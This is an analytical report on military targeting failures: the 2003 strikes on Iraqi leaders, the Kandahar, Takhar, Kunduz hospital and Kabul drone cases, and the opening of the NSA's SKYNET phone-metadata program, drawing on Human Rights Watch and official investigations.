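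CENTCOM at first attributed the shootdown of three US F-15Es to Kuwaiti air defences, which many took to mean ground-based missiles. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait* (2026) pointed to a Kuwaiti Patriot battery and linked the incident to the dangers of artificial intelligence, but offered no evidence for that link. Later reports point to an F/A-18 instead. The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that the pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fired three missiles at the F-15Es. Air Force Times (2026) also names a Kuwaiti F/A-18. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, adds that experts who studied images concluded that an F/A-18 had hit at least one of the three jets.

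Kuwaiti forces had reason to be nervous, because an Iranian drone had just got through the country's defences and killed six American soldiers at a port. But that does not explain how a pilot came to fire on three friendly aircraft, and it leaves open whether the F-15Es answered IFF queries and what controllers on the ground told him. In late September 2026 Valduga reported that the public still had no full explanation of the misidentification.

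## Why did fifty strikes on Iraqi leaders in 2003 kill none of them?

In the month after 19 March 2003, while Patriot crews watched for Iraqi missiles, American forces launched fifty air strikes at Iraqi leaders. The strikes killed dozens of civilians and none of the leaders. A Patriot crew had about a minute to decide what an object on the screen was. The staff planning a leadership strike had longer, 45 minutes in the best-known case, but they had to work out where one man was in a city they did not control, and he was probably hiding from them.

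The number fifty comes from an Air Force tally of April 2003, which lists 156 attacks on time-sensitive targets, including 102 on suspected weapons of mass destruction, 50 on leaders and 4 on terrorists. According to Slate, Human Rights Watch's *Off Target*, published in December 2003, first showed the public how persistently the Americans had tried to kill leaders from the air. In *Errors Are Seen in Early Attacks on Iraqi Leaders*, Jehl and Schmitt (2004) report that several senior military and intelligence officials confirmed that all fifty strikes had failed and said that the strikes had targeted at least 13 men.

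In the Los Angeles Times' *Elusive Hussein Escapes ‘Silver-Bullet’ First Strike*, Michael Vickers, a defence analyst and former special forces officer, said an attack on Iraq's leaders might bring "a pretty rapid regime collapse". An American executive order bans assassination, but Pentagon officials regarded Saddam Hussein as part of Iraq's military command. Human Rights Watch agreed that the laws of war allow attacks on military leaders, as long as the expected harm to civilians is not excessive.

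### From a phone call to a house

The targets came from a CIA list of 55 Iraqis, who also appeared on the playing cards that American troops carried. Some used satellite phones from Thuraya, a company in Abu Dhabi. Each phone contained a GPS chip, so when American intelligence intercepted a call, it could also get the phone's coordinates.

Analysts then had to decide who was calling. Human Rights Watch could not find out how they did this but suggested they might have matched voices against a database. The analysts also looked for a second source, usually an informant, because satellite pictures and traffic around a building had been little help in locating leaders. Staff ran a quick computer estimate of civilian harm, commanders approved the strike, and an aircraft dropped precision bombs on the coordinates.

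Iraqi leaders could have guessed that the Americans were tracking their Thuraya phones, because newspapers had reported in 2002 that the Americans were using such phones to find al-Qaeda members. On 3 April 2003 CENTCOM told its troops to stop using Thuraya phones because the service might have been compromised. Four days later an American bomber destroyed three homes in Baghdad, reportedly because of a Thuraya call. Human Rights Watch thought Iraqi leaders might have been using their phones to mislead the Americans. The officials Jehl and Schmitt interviewed also suspected deception, both by informants and by people who knew the Americans were listening, but they were not sure.

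Phone intercepts were behind fewer of the strikes than is often assumed. Human Rights Watch investigated four of the fifty and linked two to intercepts from Thuraya satellite phones, though in one of those the intercept was only a likely explanation. In the other two, the target's location reportedly came from informants.

### How Human Rights Watch investigated

Three researchers travelled through ten Iraqi cities between 29 April and 1 June 2003. They measured craters, collected weapon fragments, recorded positions with handheld GPS receivers, and read thousands of hospital records. They conducted more than 200 interviews with victims, doctors, soldiers and others, and later spoke to American and British officials.

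The researchers started from press reports of dead or injured civilians. They would seldom have heard about a bomb that fell on an empty house, so their four cases are probably worse than average. Those four strikes killed 42 civilians, but extrapolating from them to all fifty would give a misleading total.

The known death toll of 42 may leave out some strikes on leaders. Bombs killed 43 civilians in al-Rashidiyya, north of Baghdad, on 6 April, and six in the southern town of al-Shatra on 4 April. Human Rights Watch suspected that both attacks were aimed at leaders but could not confirm it. If they were, the toll would rise to 91.

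With one exception, the researchers could not interview members of the Iraqi armed forces. American officials spoke to them on condition of anonymity. The researchers did not judge how much military advantage any strike might have brought. They relied on neighbours to learn whether a leader had been present. This is weak evidence, because a man in hiding avoids being seen and the neighbours might have had reasons to deny knowing him.

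### Four strikes

| Place and date | Intended target | Reported source of the location | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Dura, Baghdad, 20 March | Saddam Hussein and his sons | CIA informant | 1 |
| Al-Tuwaisi, Basra, 5 April | General Ali Hassan al-Majid | Informants | 17 |
| Al-Mansur, Baghdad, 7 April | Saddam Hussein and one or both sons | Thuraya intercept and an informant | About 18 |
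| Al-Karrada, Baghdad, 8 April | Watban, Saddam's half-brother | Probably a Thuraya intercept | 6 |

#### Al-Dura

The war began with a leadership strike. An informant at a farm in al-Dura, a district of south-eastern Baghdad, told a CIA officer by satellite phone that Saddam was there in an underground bunker. President Bush started the war early to attack the bunker. At 3:15 in the morning two F-117 stealth aircraft dropped four 2,000-pound bunker-penetrating bombs, and more than 30 cruise missiles hit the rest of the farm.

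The farm had no bunker. The informant had used the Arabic word *manzul*, which Jehl and Schmitt report could mean either a place of refuge or a bunker, and the CIA officer translated it as "bunker". That translation also determined the choice of weapon. Two senior officials said Saddam may have been above ground in a house that the attack left standing. In 2004 the CIA still maintained that he had probably been at the farm. If he was, the tip was good and the translation may have helped him survive.

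Senior officials regarded the intelligence as highly credible for only one of the four strikes, Al-Dura. The informant died in the attack. Human Rights Watch took its casualty figures, one civilian killed and 14 wounded, from a newspaper article published two days later.

#### Al-Tuwaisi

At about 5:20 am on 5 April, American aircraft bombed a house in a residential part of Basra to kill General Ali Hassan al-Majid. He commanded southern Iraq and was nicknamed "Chemical Ali" for his role in gassing Kurds in 1988. Human Rights Watch inferred from the size of the crater that the weapon was a 500-pound laser-guided bomb, the smallest guided bomb available. An earlier bomb had apparently missed and hit a road a few hundred metres away.

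The second bomb hit the intended house and destroyed the homes on either side. Abd al-Hussain al-Tayyar, a labourer who lived in one of them, had gone out to his garden for water. He spent the day digging the bodies of seven relatives out of the rubble. In the other home, thirteen members of the Hamudi family were sheltering in a reinforced concrete room, and ten of them died.

Al-Tayyar said that members of the Iraqi intelligence service had been staying in the house between theirs, while Abid Hassan Hamudi said it was vacant. Neither man had seen al-Majid. Coalition forces captured him in August.

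The strike killed people next door even though no bomb went astray. The planners' estimate of civilian harm appears to have allowed for heavy damage, and Human Rights Watch thought they might have accepted that damage because al-Majid was so important. A CENTCOM official said the military needed smaller bombs. Those might have saved the neighbours, but they would not have killed al-Majid, because he was not in the house.

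#### Al-Mansur

On 7 April American intelligence received word that Saddam and one or both of his sons were meeting in al-Mansur, a district of Baghdad. The information reportedly came from a Thuraya satellite phone intercept, with support from an informant. A B-1B bomber dropped four 2,000-pound satellite-guided bombs 45 minutes later. The bombs left a huge crater and killed an estimated 18 civilians.

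The flight took about 12 of the 45 minutes. In the remaining 33, staff had to interpret the intelligence, choose weapons and an aim point, estimate the harm to civilians and get a decision from CENTCOM. A Defense Department official told Human Rights Watch that this was too little time to estimate civilian harm adequately. American officials later conceded that they had not considered the intelligence solid at the time. In 2004 the CIA said only that Saddam was "possibly" there. Ahmad al-Sibi, whose house stood behind the crater, said he had seen no evidence of Saddam or anyone from his government.

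#### Al-Karrada

Zaid Ratha Jabir, an engineer, had moved his family in with relatives in al-Karrada because it seemed too crowded to bomb. On the evening of 8 April they drove back to their own house, a mile away, to fetch some belongings. Two bombs hit it minutes after they set out. Jabir, his wife, their two-year-old daughter, his two sisters and an 87-year-old aunt died. The blast threw his baby daughter Dina into a garden, and she survived with broken arms and legs.

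A Defense Department official said that the target was Watban, Saddam's half-brother, and that poor communications security had given him away. Human Rights Watch took this to mean that he had made a call on a Thuraya satellite phone. Jabir's uncle wondered whether a family rival had lied to the Americans. He had no evidence for that, but nobody has explained publicly how a call by Watban led to the Jabirs' house. Coalition forces caught Watban near the Syrian border about a week later.

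### A circle 200 metres across

According to Thuraya, its phones could report their position to within 100 metres. The caller could therefore be anywhere in a circle with an area of

$$\pi \times 100^2 \approx 31{,}400 \text{ square metres}$$

or more than four football pitches. The bombs that fell on al-Mansur were much more accurate. They had a published circular error probable of 13 metres, so half of them should land within 13 metres of the aim point.

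Suppose that the planners aimed at the centre of the circle and that the caller was equally likely to be anywhere inside it. The chance that he was within 13 metres of the centre is the ratio of the two areas:

$$\left(\frac{13}{100}\right)^2 = 0.0169$$

or about 1.7 per cent. This is not quite the chance of killing him, because a 2,000-pound bomb can kill people much further away than 13 metres. If the bombs killed everyone within 50 metres, the chance would be 25 per cent.

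The chance of finding the caller within 13 metres of the centre is low even without the assumption of equal likelihood. Position errors often cluster near the middle, but if they follow a bell curve with 95 per cent of them under 100 metres, the chance is still only about 5 per cent.

A bigger bomb is more likely to kill the leader, but it also kills more civilians. If 300 civilians are spread evenly over the circle, a bomb that kills everyone within 25 metres of the centre has a 6 per cent chance of killing the leader and kills about 19 civilians. One that kills everyone within 50 metres has a 25 per cent chance and kills 75. Either way, an average of 300 civilians die for each leader killed, as many as there are in the whole circle, and only locating the leader more precisely can improve that ratio.

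Human Rights Watch took the 100-metre figure from the manufacturer's website and did not test it. American intelligence may have had a more accurate method, and a good informant could have pointed out the right house. The calculation therefore shows that a Thuraya position alone was a poor basis for a strike, but it can't prove that this error caused any particular miss.

Even an exact position would have left other problems. The intercept located a phone, which someone other than the leader might have been carrying. Thuraya phones needed an open view of the sky, so a caller had to be outdoors, and anyone who bombed a nearby house was guessing that he had gone into it. A man can walk nearly 4 kilometres in 45 minutes. Some senior officers told Jehl and Schmitt that reports may sometimes have located a leader correctly, but that the bombs arrived too late.

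### The thirty-casualty rule

Marc Garlasco headed the Pentagon's cell for high-value targets during the invasion and joined Human Rights Watch shortly after Baghdad fell. He used a program called Bugsplat to estimate the civilian harm from proposed strikes, according to the Pulitzer Center's *The U.S. Military's Assassination Problem* (2008).

If the estimate was high enough, the strike reportedly needed approval from Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld, though accounts of the threshold differ slightly. Lieutenant General Michael Moseley, who ran the air war, put it at more than 30 civilian deaths (Gordon, 2003, *U.S. Attacked Iraqi Defenses Starting in 2002*). Human Rights Watch wrote of more than thirty "casualties", a word that normally includes the wounded. Garlasco said in a 2007 television interview that 29 deaths were acceptable in a strike on Saddam, but that at 30 "we actually had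 to go to either President Bush, or Secretary of Defense Rumsfeld". Business Insider's *After the Iraq invasion, the Pentagon thought it was worth killing up* quotes the interview.

Moseley said that commanders proposed more than 50 strikes above the threshold and received approval for all of them. These are a different set from the fifty leadership strikes. The journalist Andrew Cockburn concluded that approval was "pretty much pro forma". He may be right, but every strike could also have been approved because staff had already removed the worst proposals. A CENTCOM official told Human Rights Watch that planners had started with over 11,000 aim points, dropped many and altered others to reduce the harm. They ended up with 24 to 28 targets of high concern, briefed President Bush on them and struck 20. Nobody seems to have reconciled that list with Moseley's figure of more than 50.

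It is also unclear whether the rule covered the leadership strikes. Current and former officials told Jehl and Schmitt that time-sensitive raids, including every strike on a high-value target, were exempt. Garlasco, however, used a strike on Saddam to explain how the rule worked. He had direct knowledge of the process, but several officials contradicted him. The written orders that would settle the question do not appear to be public.

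The rule would probably have made little difference to the four known cases even if it applied. Each killed fewer than thirty people, so even with an accurate forecast of the deaths, the strikes would not have needed Rumsfeld's approval. The threshold also applied to each strike separately. Fifty strikes with 29 expected civilian deaths each, or 1,450 in total, would not have needed his approval either.

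A more serious weakness is that the threshold, as these accounts describe it, did not depend on how likely the leader was to be there. Twenty-nine expected deaths counted the same whether the staff were 90 per cent or 5 per cent sure of finding Saddam. But the laws of war require commanders to weigh civilian harm against the advantage they expect, which is much smaller when a strike will probably miss its target. Human Rights Watch recommended against leadership strikes in densely populated areas unless the intelligence is highly reliable.

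### Why the failures did not stop the strikes

A long run of failures should have raised doubts about the method. If each strike had an independent one-in-five chance of killing its target, the chance of ten failures in a row would be about 1 in 9, and of twenty about 1 in 87. Well before the fiftieth strike, planners should have concluded that the chance of success per strike was much worse than one in five.

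But they could draw this conclusion only if they knew the strikes had failed, and often they did not. Aircraft and satellites could photograph a crater but not identify the people under it. After the al-Mansur attack, Major General Stanley McChrystal, a senior officer on the Joint Staff, told reporters that the assessment so far was "essentially a hole in the ground" where the military had wanted one.

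When the results of a strike were unclear, American leaders often assumed it had succeeded. Tenet, the CIA director, told colleagues he was certain that the al-Dura attack had killed Saddam. On 7 April Rumsfeld played a video of the Basra strike and announced that al-Majid's reign of terror was over. The video showed a bomb hitting a house, but al-Majid was alive elsewhere. In May, Vice President Dick Cheney said he thought "we did get Saddam Hussein" in the al-Mansur strike, and that Saddam had been seen being dug out of the rubble.

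The strikes also continued when planners doubted that earlier ones had worked. An intelligence official explained the al-Mansur attack by saying that nobody was sure the first strike had killed Saddam, so "let's have him die again". Planners see no reason to change their methods if they think a strike has succeeded, and doubt gives them a reason to try again. Only clear evidence of failure would have given them a reason to stop, and most of that evidence arrived after the fighting ended.

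The battle damage assessment staff were also overwhelmed. A senior CENTCOM official told Human Rights Watch that the process was "broken" and could not keep up with the battlefield. An Air Force study of the campaign in Afghanistan, finished in August 2003, found no mechanism for measuring how well time-sensitive targeting performed. Officers could measure its speed, however, and McChrystal publicly praised the 45 minutes at al-Mansur. In Laos the Air Force had made a similar mistake by counting reported truck kills because it couldn't count the supplies that got through.

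The American military corrected its mistakes faster in Yugoslavia in 1999 than in Iraq. After aircrews bombed civilian convoys they had mistaken for military ones, commanders changed the rules of engagement during the war. In Iraq, Human Rights Watch found only one report of aircraft mistakenly hitting a civilian vehicle, a bus on a bridge. It is much harder to establish that a leader was absent from a bombed house, especially in enemy territory, than to recognize an error when refugees lie dead on a road.

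By June 2004 coalition forces had captured or killed 43 of the 55 men on the list, none of them by air strike. Ground troops found Saddam hiding in a hole in December 2003.

### Deliberate targets and cluster munitions

Strikes on deliberate targets had a much better record in the same war. Planners estimated the civilian harm for each target, often months before the invasion, and forces attacked these targets only with precision weapons. Human Rights Watch found that these strikes generally caused few civilian casualties. Its director, Kenneth Roth, criticized other aspects of the invasion's conduct but called the planned strikes "incredibly accurate" in the Los Angeles Times article *Report Notes Toll of Cluster Bombs, Strikes in Iraq*.

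The extra time for review was only part of the reason. Ministries and barracks don't move, and most of the planned targets were in places closed to civilians. Pilots could also bomb them at night, when the streets were emptier. The planners of the Belgrade strike also had weeks for review, and they still bombed an embassy. Another month of work on the al-Mansur target would not have helped, because the tip was useless once Saddam had left.

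Attacks that killed few people could still do considerable harm. Human Rights Watch's *Conduct of the air war* (2003) reports that the city of al-Nasiriyya lost power for 30 days after American attacks on two electrical stations. The power cut interrupted water purification, and a hospital director reported infections from contaminated water.

Cluster munitions, which scatter dozens or hundreds of small bomblets over a wide area, caused far more casualties than the leadership strikes. American and British forces used almost 13,000 of them, and Human Rights Watch estimated that they killed or wounded more than 1,000 civilians. Attacks on the city of Hilla on 31 March killed at least 33 people and injured 109. Ground forces fired most of these weapons, often at Iraqi positions in residential areas.

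The leadership strikes account for a small part of the war's civilian toll. The Associated Press counted at least 3,240 civilian deaths in a survey of about half of Iraq's hospitals, and the 42 deaths in the four investigated strikes equal about 1.3 per cent of that number. Human Rights Watch concluded that attacks on leaders "likely" caused more civilian deaths than anything else in the air war. This is plausible because the planned strikes killed so few civilians, but its researchers did not count the deaths from other air attacks.

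### The Pentagon's replies and Garlasco's account

CENTCOM's spokesman, Major Pete Mitchell, responded to the report by telling the Los Angeles Times that the military had used "precise methodology and extreme caution" in choosing targets and weapons, and that coalition forces had taken extreme care to limit the loss of life. His published comments did not address why all fifty strikes had failed. General Richard Myers, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the vetting of targets "exquisite" that same week, but he was answering a question about children killed in Afghanistan.

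Other officers had defended the strikes more directly. One said that they had "demonstrated U.S. resolve and capabilities", but almost any attack would do that, even one that missed. A senior officer told Jehl and Schmitt that there had been little intelligence good enough to act on, but that "in a real fight, you go with what you've got". That is a reasonable argument for shooting at a tank that may be about to fire, but a weaker one for bombing a district crowded with civilians when the leader may not be there.

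In October 2003 Brigadier General Robert Cone, who ran the military's centre for lessons learned, acknowledged that the intelligence for strikes on Iraqi leaders had fallen short of expectations. A senior military officer said in private, "It was all just guesswork on where they were."

Garlasco has given the most detailed account of anyone involved. He watched the Basra strike on live video from a Predator drone and cheered with his colleagues when the bomb hit. Weeks later, working for Human Rights Watch, he stood in the crater and talked to the survivors. He told the Pulitzer Center that killing one particular person with a 2,000-pound bomb was much harder than most people thought. In an email to Jehl and Schmitt, he called the campaign an "abject failure" that had killed civilians and created hatred.

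Garlasco took part in the campaign and co-wrote the Human Rights Watch report that condemned it, so the report and his interviews are not fully independent sources. He knew the process from inside, however, and had little obvious reason to exaggerate his own cell's failure. Human Rights Watch said that all the report's findings came from work he did after leaving the Pentagon, and other officials have confirmed the central claim.

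His memory of the Basra video also weakens one of the report's suggestions. Human Rights Watch proposed armed Predators as a possible alternative because their cameras let operators see the target during a strike. A Predator was watching the house in Basra, but its camera could not show who was inside.

### Automated error or bad intelligence?

Most of the evidence suggests that the strikes failed because the intelligence was bad and people processed it quickly. The equipment seems to have worked roughly as its makers promised. The phones gave positions with a known margin of error, the software produced quick estimates, and the weapons hit where they were aimed, apart from one bomb in Basra. None of these accounts describes a computer choosing a leader to attack or recommending a strike. Unlike in Belgrade, old records were not the main problem.

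People made the decisive errors. They accepted an informant's word, mistranslated it, or treated a phone call as proof that the target was in a particular house. They then approved strikes in crowded districts on intelligence that some of them already considered weak. Two of the four known cases involved no phone tracking of the target, so removing the Thuraya intercepts would not have prevented them.

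Technology still made some of these mistakes easier. A satellite-guided bomb needs exact coordinates, and intercepting a phone produced coordinates in the right form, however uncertain they were. Planners could get a casualty estimate within minutes, but the software couldn't determine whether the leader was at the aim point. The Air Force's study of Afghanistan recommended examining how far the available technology was driving the doctrine for time-sensitive targets. Human Rights Watch thought a fascination with phone tracking had contributed to the failures in Iraq.

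The division of labour may have added to the danger. Kometer (2005), an Air Force officer, argues in his doctoral thesis, *Command in Air War*, that aircrews had once carried out the whole kill chain but by then often performed only the last steps. He warned that splitting the tasks could lead to accidents, because people drift from procedures in quiet periods and then work together badly when the pace rises. The al-Mansur strike fits the first part of his argument, since the B-1B crew had about 12 minutes and no apparent way to check who was in the house. No public evidence shows that anyone had drifted from procedures, and the staff may have followed them correctly and still bombed the wrong people.

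A faster process would have helped only if the leader had been at the location and left before the strike. Senior officers believed this sometimes happened, but nobody has published how many of the fifty strikes it would explain.

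## How were the wrong people and buildings struck in Afghanistan?

Some of the best-known errors in Afghanistan, where American forces fought from 2001 to 2021, began with an accurate position, whereas the strikes on Iraqi leaders failed mainly because nobody knew where the leaders were. A satellite receiver gave its own location, and a controller took it for the enemy's. Analysts located a phone correctly but, by one account, had the wrong name for its owner. A gunship crew had the right coordinates for a Taliban-held building but fired on a hospital instead. A strike team watched a car in Kabul for eight hours and misread what the driver was doing.

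### A battery change near Kandahar

On 5 December 2001, American Special Forces soldiers and allied Afghans were fighting the Taliban north of Kandahar. A controller on the ground was using a GPS receiver to work out the coordinates of a Taliban position for a B-52 bomber. When he replaced the receiver's dead battery, it restarted with its own position in place of the target's. He did not notice, and the B-52 dropped a 2,000-pound satellite-guided bomb on his own side, killing three American soldiers and five Afghans. The bomb also nearly killed Hamid Karzai, who became Afghanistan's interim leader (*The U.S. Bomb That Nearly Killed Karzai*, Los Angeles Times).

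The battery explanation comes from *'Friendly Fire' Deaths Traced to Dead Battery* (Loeb, 2002), a Washington Post article that relied on one unnamed senior defence official. Five days after it appeared, the military was still reviewing the incident, according to the Lawrence Journal-World (2002). Time magazine later repeated the explanation as fact.

Loeb and the Los Angeles Times both place the explosion right among the soldiers, as the battery explanation would predict. Pentagon officials said that day that the bomb had exploded about 100 metres from the troops (*Defense Department Report, December 5*), which fits that explanation poorly. Half of such bombs should land within 13 metres of the aim point, so one aimed at the receiver's own position should have landed much closer than 100 metres. But first-day estimates are often rough.

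The receiver apparently worked as its makers had programmed it. The trouble is that a set of coordinates looks the same whether it marks an enemy or a friend. If the Taliban position was a kilometre to the north, its latitude differed from the controller's by only

$$\frac{1\ \text{km}}{111\ \text{km per degree}} \approx 0.009^\circ$$

and every digit before the third decimal place might have been identical. A tired man under fire could easily miss that. The bomber's crew could have caught the mistake only by comparing the target with the position of the friendly troops. A receiver that showed a blank screen after a restart would have been safer than one that showed a plausible number.

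### One phone and two names

In September 2010 American special forces killed Zabet Amanullah in the north-eastern province of Takhar. *The Takhar attack*, Clark's report for the Afghanistan Analysts Network, a research group, describes him as a former Taliban commander who had laid down his arms in 2001. It argues that American analysts tracking phones had merged his identity with that of Muhammad Amin, a serving Taliban official.

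A phone intercept identifies a SIM card or a handset, and somebody then has to attach a name to it. Suppose analysts following a Taliban official find a number that seems to be his but belongs to an acquaintance. They then add the acquaintance's calls and journeys to the official's file. Each new position is accurate, but none of the new material shows whether the name is right. By the time of the strike, the analysts may have months of surveillance that all depends on one early guess.

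In Takhar, on Clark's account, the strike hit the person the analysts were tracking, but they were wrong about who he was. This was almost the reverse of the problem in the 2003 strikes in Iraq, where a satellite phone might belong to the right man but locate him only to within 100 metres. Checking the phone's position again would not have helped in Takhar, because the analysts needed someone who knew Amanullah and could say who he was.

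The NATO-led force in Afghanistan rejected this account. It maintained that Amanullah was a name Amin used, and that the strike had killed its intended target. Michael Semple, a researcher who had studied the Taliban for years, later said he had met Amin alive in Pakistan. If he was right about whom he met, Clark was right that Amin and Amanullah were two men. A London judge refused to let a related case go to judicial review, but that ruling did not decide who had been killed.

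### The hospital in Kunduz

U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) is the most detailed public record of any of these strikes and draws on the aircraft's video and radio recordings. The strike hit a trauma hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders) in the northern city of Kunduz.

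The Taliban captured Kunduz on 28 September 2015. Two days later American and Afghan special forces fought their way back in and set up a defensive position in the police chief's compound. As the fighting worsened, MSF sent its hospital's coordinates to several American and Afghan headquarters. The hospital had been on the American no-strike list, at the correct location, for almost a year.

On the night of 2 October an Afghan unit planned to clear a Taliban-held government compound. The compound was 500 metres from the Americans and out of their sight. An AC-130U gunship, which circles a target and fires from its side, came to provide support. It had taken off 69 minutes early because troops were reported to be under fire, so the crew had missed their briefing and lacked the usual information. On the way, one of the aircraft's communications systems failed. Over the city the pilot took evasive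 action against a threat from the ground, which made it harder for the sensors to locate a precise point.

The American controller on the ground radioed the correct coordinates of the Taliban-held compound. When the crew entered them, the sensors pointed at the middle of a field. The crew looked around for something that might be the target and picked a large compound about 300 metres away, which was the hospital.

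The first wrong input was therefore the sensors' aim, not the coordinates. The intended target was about 400 metres north-east of the hospital. The investigation gives the hospital's direction from the field as both south-west and due south, so the target was between 100 and 280 metres from the field. It was probably closer than the hospital to the point on the screen.

The crew then spent more than an hour over the hospital before firing, and during that time they asked good questions.

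| Chance to catch the error | What happened |
|---|---|
| The no-strike list shows the hospital at its true location | The crew have no ready access to the list and do not compare the compound with it |
| The navigator says the coordinates fall in a field and asks whether the large compound nearby is the target | The ground commander consults the Afghans, and the controller says yes 15 seconds later |
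| From directly overhead, the crew enter the coordinates again and see the real target | They ask for a description, and it fits the hospital too |
| The crew ask which rule permits the attack | The controller cites collective self-defence, though the crew have seen no hostile act |
| The crew ask whether the target is the T-shaped building | The controller confirms it from the Afghans' description; the hospital's main building is T-shaped |
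| The crew send the target's location to a higher headquarters | They do so only seconds before they fire |

The second look at the coordinates was the best of these chances. The sensors were accurate by then, and they showed a building that one crew member compared to a county prison. The crew now had two candidates and asked the ground force for a description to choose between them. The controller described an outer wall, several buildings and an arched gate on the north side, which was too vague to distinguish the two compounds. The coordinates did distinguish them, because the compounds were 400 metres apart, but the crew went back to the one they had seen first.

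The confirmations were worth little because they came from people who could not see what the crew saw. Neither the ground commander nor the controller had seen the Taliban-held compound. The Afghans knew what their target looked like, but the question reached them second-hand. They could truthfully say yes to "Is it a large compound?" whichever compound the crew was watching. The crew also supplied the answer by mentioning a T when they asked about the building's shape. Asking only what shape it was would have been a better test.

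Once everyone believed that the Taliban held the compound, they treated the people inside it as enemies. When the navigator reported nine adult men walking around, the controller immediately answered that the Taliban controlled the place, so the nine were hostile. Investigators found that this violated the American commander's guidance. It also meant that the crew's observations could no longer show that the identification was wrong, because a hospital porter would have been classed as hostile just as a Taliban fighter would.

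When the controller asked the crew to "soften the target" for the Afghans, they seemed confused and asked what he meant. The television camera operator complained to his colleagues that the controller was being very vague, but nobody treated this as a reason to stop.

The gunship opened fire at 2:08 a.m. and fired 211 rounds over the next half hour. MSF staff began calling American officials at 2:19. U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* says the officials did not at first know who was shooting, because there was fighting all over the city. Messages passed through several headquarters before the ground commander realised what the gunship was hitting and stopped it at about 2:38, roughly 19 minutes after the first call.

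The investigation counted at least 30 dead. Doctors Without Borders (MSF) later raised the toll to 42, including 14 of its own staff (Doctors Without Borders, 2016). The American government did not independently verify either number.

#### Explanations and replies

U.S. Central Command's *CENTCOM releases investigation into airstrike on Doctors Without Borders trauma center* (2016) attributes the strike to human error made worse by failures of process and equipment, along with fatigue. General Joseph Votel, who headed the command, defended the soldiers at a press briefing. *'Fog of War' Led to Deadly Kunduz Hospital Strike* (2016) quotes him as saying that "they were trying to do the right thing".

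Equipment explains a good deal of the error. Without the evasive flying, the crew would probably have seen the right compound first, and with a working data link they might have had the no-strike list. But by the second look, the sensors were pointing at the right compound, and the crew disregarded the result. According to the military's summary, the hospital also had no red cross or similar symbol that the crew could readily see at night. A visible symbol might have prevented the strike, though the military already knew the hospital's location.

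The investigation blamed failures of leadership at many levels over several days. General John Campbell, the American commander in Afghanistan, had ordered the investigation but approved only some of its general findings. He rejected the rest as unrelated to the immediate cause of the strike. He also commanded one of the headquarters that had received the hospital's coordinates before the strike, so he was not a neutral judge of which failures were relevant.

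The inquiry named 16 service members whose conduct might deserve discipline. They faced measures such as reprimands, retraining and, for one officer, removal from command. Campbell concluded that some had broken the laws of war and the rules of engagement, but that this was not a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. MSF was given a two-hour oral briefing the day before the report's release and first saw the report on the day it came out. MSF said it would need time to judge whether the American account answered its many outstanding questions.

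The no-strike list was correct in Kunduz, unlike in Belgrade, but the aircrew could not easily check it. The military has since loaded the list onto aircraft before take-off.

### Eight hours watching a white Corolla

On 29 August 2021 an American drone killed Zemari Ahmadi and nine members of his family outside their home in Kabul. Ahmadi, who was 43, worked for Nutrition and Education International, an American aid organisation. Seven of the dead were children. The Center for Civilians in Conflict, an advocacy group, lists their ages as 16, 10, 7, 6, 3, 3 and 2.

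The strike took place the day before the final American evacuation flights left Kabul, and soon after an attack that killed 13 American service members. Intelligence led the strike team to expect another attack. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, who later investigated the strike, told reporters that the team had identified a white Toyota Corolla as a vehicle of interest because it was linked to particular locations. He called that conclusion reasonable. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the team was then affected by confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information as support for what one already believes.

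The car belonged to Ahmadi, and the team watched him drive it around Kabul. They had nobody on the ground to check what he was doing. General Said stressed that the team was also following other vehicles and other reported threats.

It may seem that eight hours of watching should correct a bad first guess. A calculation with invented numbers shows how it can do the opposite. Suppose that the team begins with a 10 per cent suspicion that the driver is an attacker, or odds of 1 to 9. Once an hour he does something ordinary, such as stopping at an office or loading the boot. An aid worker is as likely to do this as an attacker, so it should not change the odds. But if the watchers treat each event as 1.5 times as likely from an attacker, the odds after eight hours are

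$$\frac{1}{9} \times 1.5^8 \approx 2.8$$

which is a probability of about 74 per cent. The driver has done nothing suspicious, and the team has become more confident only because it watched him for longer.

The last chance to stop the strike came two minutes before the launch, when the video showed a child in the compound. CBS News quotes General Said as saying the team "100% did not pick up on the child". Investigators found the child when they reviewed the footage, already knowing that children had died there. The team was watching the same footage for a car and a driver, with minutes to decide. That makes the failure understandable, but it also means live video protected the family much less than its quality would suggest.

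Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes* places the strike team in Qatar, while Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* places its commander in Kabul. Both may be true, and a team split between two countries would have had more opportunities for the "communication breakdowns" that General Said also identified. He did not say publicly which messages failed to get through.

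General Said interviewed 29 people about the Kabul drone strike and found no violation of the law, according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). He called the cause an "aggregate process breakdown", according to Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021). The full report is secret, and the military published one page of findings. The Intercept (2021) objected that he had not shared the specific intelligence behind the strike and argued that the evidence for such attacks is often "razor thin".

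The objection matters most for the first step. General Said could call the link between the car and the suspect locations reasonable, but nobody outside the military can see what that link was. Perhaps the locations were wrong, or the car was confused with one of the many other white Corollas, or Ahmadi had an innocent reason to be there. Each of these errors would need a different remedy.

In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) attributes both the Kunduz and the Kabul strikes to confirmation bias. That describes Kabul well but only part of what happened in Kunduz, where the crew noticed the discrepancy, asked about it several times and received wrong answers.

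### SKYNET and 55 million phones

The team in Kabul judged a man by how closely his movements resembled an attacker's. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had tried something similar by computer across Pakistan. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), a set of leaked NSA slides from June 2012, describes a program that looked for al-Qaeda couriers there. The program used phone metadata, such as when and where a phone made calls, not the content of the calls.

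The program started with seven phones that the NSA believed belonged to couriers. Analysts described each phone by 80 features of how it was used and how it moved. Couriers moved around more than most people, for instance, so their phones connected to more cell towers. The computer then compared other phones with these seven.

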